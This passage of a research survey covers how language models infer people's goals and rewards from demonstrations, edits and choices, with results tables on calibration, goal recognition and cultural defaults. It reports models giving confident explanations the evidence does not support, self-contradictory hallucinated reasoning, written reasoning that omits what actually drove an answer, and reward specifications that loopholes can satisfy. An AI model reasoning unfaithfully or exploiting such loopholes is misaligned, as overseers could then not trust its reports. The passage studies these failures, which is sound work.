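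The second test used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with four simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. Agents trained on the programs GPT-4o wrote earned 77% to 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with GAIL on 200 demonstrations earned 74% to 101% as much, and did better than GRACE's agents on the humanoid, the most complex body. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid. Finding a reward took about 2,000 model calls per task. The paper does not give the number of demonstrations GRACE used here, so these results don't show whether GRACE needs fewer than GAIL.

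The third test used people's recordings of the Clock app on Android phones as demonstrations. Twelve showed setting a timer, and each of two stopwatch tasks had 8. About 800 negative trajectories came from other apps. Ranking accuracy again reached 1.0. The researchers then trained agents on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator, but report the success rate only as an averaged learning curve.

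### What a perfect score leaves open

On the level with two doors, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. On the level with two balls, it sometimes wrote one that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. In BabyAI, only the last state of each demonstration counts as expert behaviour, and two open doors look much the same whichever opened first. So unless a negative example shows the doors opening in the wrong order, a program that checks the order can have the same fitness as one that doesn't. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors, but a person has to think of it or an agent has to produce it by chance.

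Unlike the score in "learning the prior", GRACE's fitness score has no term for how plausible a program is. When two programs fit equally well, the choice between them depends on which programs the language model happened to write, so the model's writing tendencies act as the generalization prior.

The fourth step can break some ties by exposing loopholes, though only the MuJoCo experiments used it. However, it labels everything the trained agent does as negative. The person may be just as happy if the robot carries the mug around the far side of the laptop, but the search will favour programs that score that route low. A builder could have the person sort the new trajectories before adding them.

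The negative examples also determine how hard the test is. In the Android experiment, a program that only recognised the Clock app would have rejected most of them. The language model could also choose which states in the human recordings counted as success, and the rest became negatives. If it misreads the task when choosing these states, a program can get a perfect score by repeating the mistake.

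### The right quantities in the wrong formula

An experiment by Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, shows how a readable reward can name everything that matters and still be a poor reward. They asked GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. The model received a short task description and the simulator's source code without its reward function, but no demonstrations. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, and added them up:

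reward = speed term + 0.5 × upright term + 0.5 × height term

Each term is at most 1, so the maximum is 2. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by speed:

reward = posture × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

Here posture combines uprightness and height, and both quantities run from 0 to 1. The two formulas value the same behaviour very differently:

| Behaviour | GPT-5's reward, share of maximum | Benchmark's reward, share of maximum |
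|---|---|---|
| Walks upright at 1 metre per second | 100% | 100% |
| Stands still | 50% | 17% |
| Walks upright at 2 metres per second | 50% | 100% |
| Lies flat and slides at 1 metre per second | 62% | 13% |

GPT-5's speed term is a bell curve centred on 1 metre per second, so it penalises walking faster than that, even though the task allows it. The curve is also nearly flat at low speeds. Going from a standstill to 0.1 metres per second adds only about 0.001 to the reward, so a walker that has learned to stand has almost no incentive to take its first step.

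Ranking accuracy would probably not reveal this fault. A demonstrator walking at 1 metre per second scores higher than a walker that stands still or falls, so the program would rank the examples correctly. The fault shows up when an agent trains on the reward, or when somebody calculates the reward for a few cases, as in the table.

ELEMENTAL avoids asking the model for weights. After each round of training, it compares the total of each feature in the demonstrations with the total in the robot's behaviour:

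change in weights ∝ demonstration totals − robot totals

If the demonstrator and the robot have equal totals for posture but the robot has not moved forward, IRL adjusts only the weight on speed. Each repetition lowers the reward for standing still relative to walking. But IRL can only adjust the weights in a sum of features, so if the reward needs a product of features, the language model has to propose that product as a feature.

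Chen and colleagues compared ELEMENTAL with EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward from a text description. ELEMENTAL received five demonstrations by trained agents for each task. It did better than EUREKA on eight of nine simulated robot tasks, by 42.3% on average. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced working code for it. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first drafts ran without errors, compared with less than half of EUREKA's.

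The researchers also changed the running task for the simulated ant, in case the model had memorised a published reward. When the ant had to run backwards, ELEMENTAL scored 9.30 and EUREKA 5.62. With weaker gravity, the scores were 5.89 and 4.39. But EUREKA was not given demonstrations, so part of ELEMENTAL's advantage may come from that extra information rather than from using IRL to set the weights. ELEMENTAL also took longer, averaging 168 minutes per task compared with EUREKA's 68.

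Cao and colleagues instead keep the model's reward and add a correction, which a neural network learns from choices between pairs of short clips. The correction ranges only from −1 to 1, so it cannot outweigh the initial reward unless that reward is on a similar scale. In most of their experiments, a script made the choices using the true reward.

The correction can make up for even a very bad initial reward. A robot trained with a handwritten reward for pressing a button still reached a 100% success rate when the reward's sign was reversed. On a door-unlocking task, though, learning with a reversed reward was slower than with an existing method that learns from choices alone. The correction also makes the reward somewhat harder to read, because the code is now only part of it and the rest is in a network's weights.

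### Principles inferred from people's choices

Identifying what matters and working out how to combine it are also separate problems when people choose between two texts. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns such choices into a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The system groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then votes on every pair according to each principle, and the principles with the most correct votes minus incorrect votes go on the list. A language model then tests the list by using it to judge new pairs.

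Agreement with ordinary human choices is a weak test of a list of principles, because language models often agree with those choices without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in one dataset. Using principles derived from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the choices in 65 held-out pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. With 324 pairs for deriving principles and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The method depended on testing the principles against data and filtering them. Without that step, performance fell on every dataset and was no better than chance on the reversed data.

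A principle may predict choices without being the reason for them. Some lists of principles included a preference for wordy answers, which the people choosing probably never followed consciously. Different lists may also explain the same data equally well.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ordinary human choices from three datasets, with six model set-ups. The lists predicted 64.5% of held-out choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the judging model with a simple majority vote among the principles, accuracy was 60.7%. The two ways of applying the same list agreed on only 73.4% of pairs.

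Suppose a list favours accuracy, brevity and politeness. The first of two answers is more accurate, while the second is shorter and more polite. A majority vote across the three criteria picks the second answer, but a judge who ranks accuracy highest picks the first. Both decisions are consistent with the list.

Models also disagreed about what individual principles meant. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted the same way 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within the same model. Clifford and colleagues tried discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they failed. The judging model's agreement with the majority vote rose to 78.4%, but its accuracy rose only to 65.5%. A builder who relies on written rules should therefore score them together with the model that applies them, and score them again whenever that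 model changes.

### Preferences inferred from edits

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts, and the corrections are evidence of what they wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a general scheme for learning preferences from these edits, and CIPHER, a method that follows it. For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and writes a draft to match. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model writes a sentence describing the preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores it for next time. The score is the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces, so lower is better.

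GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 documents per task, with a different preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. Accuracy in the table is how often the inferred preference was closer to the correct preference than to the preferences for other types of document. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20 for summaries and 0.25 for emails.

| Method | Summaries: edits | Summaries: accuracy | Emails: edits | Emails: accuracy |
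|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | – | 31,103 | – |
| One preference, inferred early, for all documents | 65,218 | 0.218 | 24,562 | 0.263 |
| CIPHER, version with fewest edits to summaries | 32,974 | 0.478 | 10,058 | 0.467 |
| CIPHER, version with fewest edits to emails | 35,811 | 0.478 | 8,391 | 0.363 |
| CIPHER, version with most accurate preferences | 37,637 | 0.565 | 12,634 | 0.487 |
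| True preference given | 6,573 | 1.000 | 1,851 | 1.000 |

On the summarization task, applying one preference in every case did worse than learning no preferences. Gao and colleagues suggest that a draft based on a specific but wrong preference is further from what the user wants than a neutral draft. The version of CIPHER with the most accurate preferences needed more edits than the other two versions on both tasks, so a builder who chooses a system by its edit score may not get the one that infers the user's preferences most accurately.

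*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) found that a system's accuracy at inferring the preferences in the benchmark was only weakly related to how well it wrote. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's metrics, editing process and choice of preferences for the simulated user. Better evidence about the user may be inconvenient to collect. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that requiring people to write summaries from scratch, to make inference easier, would probably worsen their experience.

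### What people can and cannot find by reading

Sapora and colleagues published the reward program that GRACE wrote for the task of setting a timer. The program gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer has not started. A comment in the code describes this behavior, so a reader can decide whether it is acceptable.

Another assumption, which is harder to notice, is that a request without digits means a goal of 60 seconds. For the request "set a timer for half an hour", the program would therefore reward a one-minute timer. Scoring would reveal this only if a recording used such wording. A reader could find it in the code, but the program is more than 200 lines long, and many people who demonstrate tasks cannot read Python.

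Ordinary English is easier to read but can also mislead. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), one model watches video of a robot and judges whether it has succeeded. A second model repeatedly rewrites the judge's instruction, and the system keeps a new version if it improves the judgements on three demonstrations. Unfinished portions of the demonstrations serve as the negative examples. On a task of moving a can, the judge reported success in 26.1% of the unfinished clips when given the original instruction. The best rewritten instruction reduced this to zero, but the judge then missed 31.2% of real successes.

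This trade-off follows from the score:

score = share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

The original instruction scores 0.749. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "failure" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, although it would make a useless reward. Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times from different starting points to avoid getting stuck on such an instruction. With the rewritten instructions, robots learned simulated tasks more successfully, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a handmade success test.

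Some of the winning instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because it looked red to the judge when it lined up with the robot's gripper. A person checking the instruction would want to correct the colour, but that could make the reward less accurate, because the wrong word matches how the judge sees the stick. If the mistake is left in, the instruction may stop working when the camera or the lighting changes.

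## Confident readings that the evidence does not support

Anyone could check the video and see that the judge was wrong to call a blue stick red. A false statement about a demonstrator's aim is harder to catch because the video doesn't show the aim, and language models state aims fluently whether or not they have grounds for them. A confabulation is a fluent, specific explanation that the evidence given to the model does not support.

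An interpreter confabulates when it confidently gives a reading that the evidence does not support. Suppose a person steers a mug around a laptop, then carries a book straight over it, and the interpreter answers "keep liquids away from electronics". If the laptop was borrowed and the person drinks coffee over their own devices, the reading is wrong, but it is an error rather than a confabulation because it was the best reading available. Another demonstration could correct it. If the interpreter gives the same answer after seeing the person only pick up the mug, it has confabulated, even if the answer is right.

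An interpreter can confabulate in three ways:

- It commits to a specific aim on too little evidence, as GIFT's demand for three specific motivations encourages it to do.
- It keeps the same reading when the evidence changes.
- It composes an explanation after choosing the answer, so the reasons it lists may have played no part in the choice.

### Recognising a goal from part of a plan

To measure confabulation, researchers need cases in which they know both the true aim and how much the evidence reveals about it. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, used a standard set of such cases. An artificial agent carries out a plan, and the model sees some of its actions and a list of candidate goals, one of which is the true one. The problems came from four planning domains:

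| Domain | What it involves | Average number of candidate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Stacking lettered blocks | 20 |
| Campus | Short, simple plans | 2 |
| Driverlog | Drivers, trucks and packages | 7 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | Very long plans with many interdependent objects | 7 |

The prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no solved examples. The model had to give each candidate goal a probability, list those tied for the highest, and then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was on the list.

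For comparison, the researchers ran a method without a language model. It uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include:

score of a goal = its landmarks observed so far / all its landmarks

If the agent has performed three of one goal's four landmarks and two of another's five, the goals score 0.75 and 0.4, and the method picks the first. It knows nothing about what agents usually want, so its accuracy gives an idea of how much the actions themselves reveal. The following table shows accuracy across all four domains:

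| Share of actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate when given the whole plan than when given a tenth of it. Qwen often returned an empty or unusable answer, so its low scores are weak evidence of how it interprets behaviour.

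A model can score higher on accuracy by listing more goals. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS listed 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method 1.3. Precision, which here gives less credit for longer lists, was 27.6% for GPT-OSS and 39.4% for the landmark method. GPT-OSS's early lead in accuracy therefore comes largely from hedging, which is sensible when there is little evidence. Given the whole plan, it listed 1.3 goals and had a precision of 94.2%, the highest of all.

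GPT-5.4 narrowed its answers too soon. When the share of actions it was shown rose from 10% to 30%, its list shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0, and its accuracy fell by ten points. The extra actions did not justify narrowing the list that much.

GPT-4o used the evidence slightly more than its flat accuracy suggests. Its list shrank from 4.1 goals to 1.8 with no loss of accuracy, so its precision doubled from 16% to 32%. In the Dock-Worker Robots domain, however, its precision was 13% after it saw complete plans averaging 52 actions, which is about the same as picking one of the seven candidates at random.

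Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in their ability to combine evidence rather than in their knowledge of the domains. Part of the difference may come from how long they reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. The required list and explanation would fill most of a 1,200-token answer, so GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o probably did little reasoning before they gave their scores, while GPT-OSS probably reasoned at length. Length is not enough by itself, since Qwen produced even more tokens. But a builder whose interpreter ignores evidence should try having it reason before answering, before paying for a larger model.

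Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the stronger models released since. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer systems, using games whose rules the player must discover. In winning runs, AI agents later corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, a similar share to people's 11 of 15. Recent agents can therefore revise their beliefs, but an agent that never did so would be less likely to win and be counted. False beliefs about a game also tend to make moves fail, a signal that an interpreter reading a recording doesn't get.

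### An explanation that contradicts itself

In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o saw 70% of the actions. It listed several of them in its explanation: the agent moved block T from W to M, took R off A and put it on the table, placed A on W, and finally placed T on H. GPT-4o concluded from these moves that the goal must have T on H, A on W and R on the table.

GPT-4o then wrote that only one candidate, a tower with M on O and O on W, would produce such a state, and gave that candidate a probability of 1.0. But it had just placed A on W, and in Blocks World only one block can sit directly on another. Gusmão and colleagues call this a hallucination because the conclusion suddenly introduces M and O. (M appeared earlier, as the block that T briefly rested on, but O did not.) A reviewer who checked only the listed actions would probably have approved the explanation, because the fault lies in the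 step from the actions to the goal.

In another problem, GPT-4o was given a single action, the agent picking up block O, and chose one goal although several others fitted equally well. Its choice was correct, so a test that counts only correct answers would record a success. An interpreter that makes lucky guesses on familiar tasks may do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Some of the wrong answers look more like understandable mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.4 saw a complete plan that built a tower of C on U on T, exactly as one candidate goal required. It chose a taller tower instead because it took the actions for part of a longer plan, and the prompt did not specify whether any actions were missing. Developers can prevent this kind of mistake by stating in the prompt whether the recording is complete.

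### Readings that do not change

Several demonstrations can reveal an aim that a single one leaves unclear, but only if the interpreter revises its reading. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated travellers in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each traveller had fixed, hidden preferences about these features. The researchers measured how often each model could then predict the traveller's choice among new flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

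| Predictor | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

The choices contained enough information to reach 81%, but most of the models used little of it. They did not improve meaningfully when asked to reason step by step or when given 30 rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives an example in which models instead assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that assumes this would report that a traveller wants low prices even after the traveller had picked an expensive direct flight three times.

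Training largely repaired the problem. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, which raised its accuracy after five rounds to 61%. When they trained it on the Bayesian calculation's recommendations, accuracy rose to 76%, although many of those were wrong. They had expected this because the calculation's guesses show a model how to stay uncertain and adjust as evidence arrives. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and products. To create such training data for demonstrations, a builder would need some tasks simple enough for an exact calculation.

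In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the model trained on the Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. They also estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity. The model trained on right answers held more information about the traveller than its recommendations used. So new evidence may be represented inside an interpreter even when it does not change the interpreter's answer.

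Other studies found that models update fairly well. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models the results of biased coin flips. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also found that large models update in a roughly Bayesian way, but the order of the evidence mattered. When weak evidence of guilt followed strong evidence, the models became much less likely to convict. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference, and even weak evidence of guilt should never lower the probability of guilt.

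The coin and flight results probably differ because it is obvious what a coin flip implies about the coin. To learn from a flight choice, a model must work out how each possible preference would rank all three flights. Demonstrations are more like flight choices than coin flips.

Long conversations make it harder for models to update their beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in early rounds, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than their stated beliefs, and that their updating got worse as games went on. It may therefore help to present all the demonstrations together in a fresh prompt instead of adding them one by one to a long conversation.

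### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Weakly supported readings would do less harm if the interpreter reported how unsure it was. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. In one set, the model estimated a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. It also stated how likely its estimate was to fall within a certain number of years of the actual age, and official life tables gave the true probability.

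| Questions | Average stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy. If interpreters do the same, they will be most overconfident when a demonstration is ambiguous, which is when a builder most needs a warning. Models that reason before answering did much better. On the age questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

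ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their confidence with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), but five models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

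Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.247 by stating 55% for every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and would have scored about 0.182 by stating 76% for every answer. Its actual score was much lower, which shows that its stated confidence partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An interpreter needs this separation as well as calibration, because one that states 76% for every reading and is right 76% of the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the builder which readings to check.

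Small models seem particularly prone to overconfidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A model's internal signals may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they are right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) identified components in two models that inflate stated confidence in wrong answers, and improved calibration by intervening on them. Builders can use such methods only on models whose internals they can access, which excludes most commercial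 models.

All these tests used questions with known answers. Good calibration on them does not guarantee the same about what people want, so a builder should also compare the interpreter's stated confidence with the demonstrators' verdicts. If people confirm only 12 of 20 readings that the interpreter gave with 90% confidence, such readings are right about 60% of the time on that kind of task.

### Whether the explanation reflects what drove the answer

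An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In the goal-recognition test, the models gave their scores before their explanations, so the explanations could not have influenced the scores. Gusmão and colleagues therefore treat them as justifications after the fact. They also found that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal listed, and an explanation about blocks would not reveal that influence.

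When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning can affect the answer, but it may not. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though it adds that they are more faithful than other models. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

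Whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer depends partly on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning influences the answer more on harder problems and in models trained to reason, while larger models without such training often answer without relying on it. In everyday demonstrations, a capable model can often guess the person's aim from the names of the objects alone, so its account of the person's movements may have played no part in the guess.

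Developers' reports are not enough to determine how faithful a particular model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically report such results in its safety framework reports.

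A builder should treat an interpreter's explanation as a list of claims to check. If the explanation says the mug stayed 30 centimetres from the laptop, the builder can check that against the recording, but not whether the distance was the reason for the interpreter's reading. To find that out, the builder has to change that distance in the evidence and see whether the reading changes.

It is easier to ensure that the robot's behaviour follows the reading. TidyBot's model placed new objects using only the rule it had written, so editing that rule would change where objects went, however the model had arrived at it. If the later step also receives the demonstrations, the robot's behaviour may not follow the rule that people reviewed.

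### Predicting what the person would do under each aim

One reader of Armstrong's proposal suggested having the language model predict behaviour from goals instead of guessing the goal directly. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a forward method of this kind:

1. A language model lists possible preferences.
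2. At each moment, it estimates how likely each available action would be under each preference, given what the person can see.
3. Once the person acts, ordinary code updates the probability of each preference by Bayes' rule.

In the first test, a simulated person looks for lunch. The person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, reaches a room where they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. The sensible reading is that they prefer Japanese food and settled for Chinese.

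Suppose two hypotheses, "Japanese first, then Chinese" and "Chinese first", are equally likely. Walking past the open Chinese restaurant might have a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.05 under the second, and turning back after seeing that the Japanese restaurant is closed might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.72 and 0.045, so the probability of "Japanese first" is 0.94. The final action slightly favours "Chinese first", so an interpreter that considered only where the person ate would get the answer wrong.

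The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 possible preferences. When they asked it directly for the probabilities, it assigned the right preference only 1.2%, less than the 5% an even split would give. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 11.9%, and the forward method raised it to 48.4%. The forward method's reading did respond to the evidence, since it gave the same preference only 0.3% when the person made the same moves but the Japanese restaurant was open.

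The method also allows for choices that circumstances forced on someone. In another test, a simulated office worker called Alice liked Thai and Indian food, but illness or a lack of options kept her from choosing it at three of four meals. Direct questioning gave a 62% probability that she preferred plain or comfort food and 5% that she preferred Thai or Indian. The forward method gave Thai or Indian 37%. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot can use only the objects on the table, so they often can't choose what they prefer either.

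On 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment for objects, the method identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person had a false belief, the method scored 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 and 76.7% for people. It might therefore misread someone who carries a full mug over a laptop because they think the mug is empty.

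Having ordinary code do the arithmetic made the method work with weaker models. The results then correlated with an exact calculation for all seven language models tested, compared with only three when the models did the final update themselves. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model's action probabilities similarly, but keeps only the goal with the highest total, which hides near-ties.

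*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to video. One model proposes possible intentions, and a second picks whichever of the top five best fits the video. The system reached up to 80% accuracy, which the paper describes as 30% above the baseline and equal to human performance. The design is inspired by forward simulation, but the second model ranks the intentions directly and does not predict what the person would do under each. The researchers trained both models on examples with known intentions, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the two-step design.

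The language model still supplies the hypotheses, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that it may propose biased or stereotyped ones. It may also leave out the true aim, as with the wet varnish. To guard against that omission, a builder can add a "something else" hypothesis, which treats every available action as equally likely. If no listed aim predicts the person's actions better than that, "something else" will gain probability, and the system can ask the person instead of guessing.

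## Cultural defaults and assumptions of rationality

An interpreter can also go wrong by listing the person's real aim but giving it too little weight. Language models learn from text what people tend to want, and text is an uneven record. Some groups write far more than others, few people write down reasons that everyone around them already knows, and editors remove a lot of muddled thinking before publication. A generalization prior learned from such text favours the reasons of people who write a lot, and favours sensible reasons over confused ones.

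### How many demonstrations a wrong default costs

Suppose a family keeps a holy book on the dining table, and a robot learns from them how to clear the dishes. Out of respect, the demonstrator never carries anything over the book. The interpreter considers "keep liquids away from paper" 20 times as likely as the real reason. A detour with a full mug is equally likely under both readings, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A detour with a dry plate is more informative. Suppose it has a probability of 0.8 under the real reason and 0.4 under the default, because people sometimes take a detour for no reason. By Bayes' rule, each such detour then halves the odds against the real reason:

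| Detours with a dry plate | Odds against the real reason | Probability of the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.625 to 1 | 62% |

After three demonstrations, a robot that acts on the most likely interpretation will still carry dry plates over the book. It takes five demonstrations to overturn the default, or six if the starting odds were 40 to 1. The prior therefore hardly matters for someone who gives 50 informative demonstrations, but it decides the outcome for someone who gives three. A family whose reason matches the default doesn't need to give the extra demonstrations.

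If the builder treats the interpreter's reading as certain and it is wrong, the real reason has a probability of zero. Each demonstration only multiplies that probability, so it stays at zero no matter how many follow. A system treats a reading as certain whenever it turns the most likely sentence into a fixed reward and discards the others.

### What value surveys show

Researchers first measured cultural defaults by giving models questionnaires written for people. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions disproportionately resembled those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Atari and colleagues found that models' answers to psychological tests were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. Durmus and colleagues found that gaps remained even when the prompt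 named a country to represent. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of national values. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models and data from 88 countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expressive half.

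The exact positions were much less reliable. When the researchers changed the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. They also calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Because the denominator is a comparison between models, this mainly casts doubt on claims that one model is more Western than another, and less on the finding that they all lean the same way. A builder choosing between two interpreters on cultural grounds should test both with several prompt wordings, since the difference may come from the prompt.

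### Everyday norms

Everyday norms usually matter more than opinions about God or abortion in deciding how a robot should clear a table. Language models capture surprisingly little of how these norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing or reading a newspaper, in one of 10 situations. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then estimated the average rating in each society.

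The models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They also had trouble identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If that is right, it is a problem for household robots, because most of what people demonstrate to a robot is as ordinary as reading a newspaper.

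When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to the ones they gave for the United States in three cases out of four, and the United States was second closest in the fourth. But survey answers from between 3 and 23 other societies matched these default ratings better than Americans' answers did. So the default resembles how the models rate for the United States, which may not match an American demonstrator's views either.

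The survey is an imperfect standard because its participants were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of them were students. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved the match, so the choice of participants probably does not explain the result.

A model's defaults can override what someone meant. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared how people and six models corrected a note "to reflect proper grammar" when the note contained Pittsburgh dialect, such as "yinz" for "you all". People kept the dialect words 76% of the time, and three of the models did so at least 70% of the time. Llama 3 kept them 6% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 never did. Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 evidently took the request to mean "write standard English", whereas most people seem to have thought the writer wanted to keep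 sounding like themselves. Some defaults also differed from American usage. When standardising a list of dates, 70% of the American participants put the month first, but three models preferred to put the day first.

### Naming a culture in the prompt

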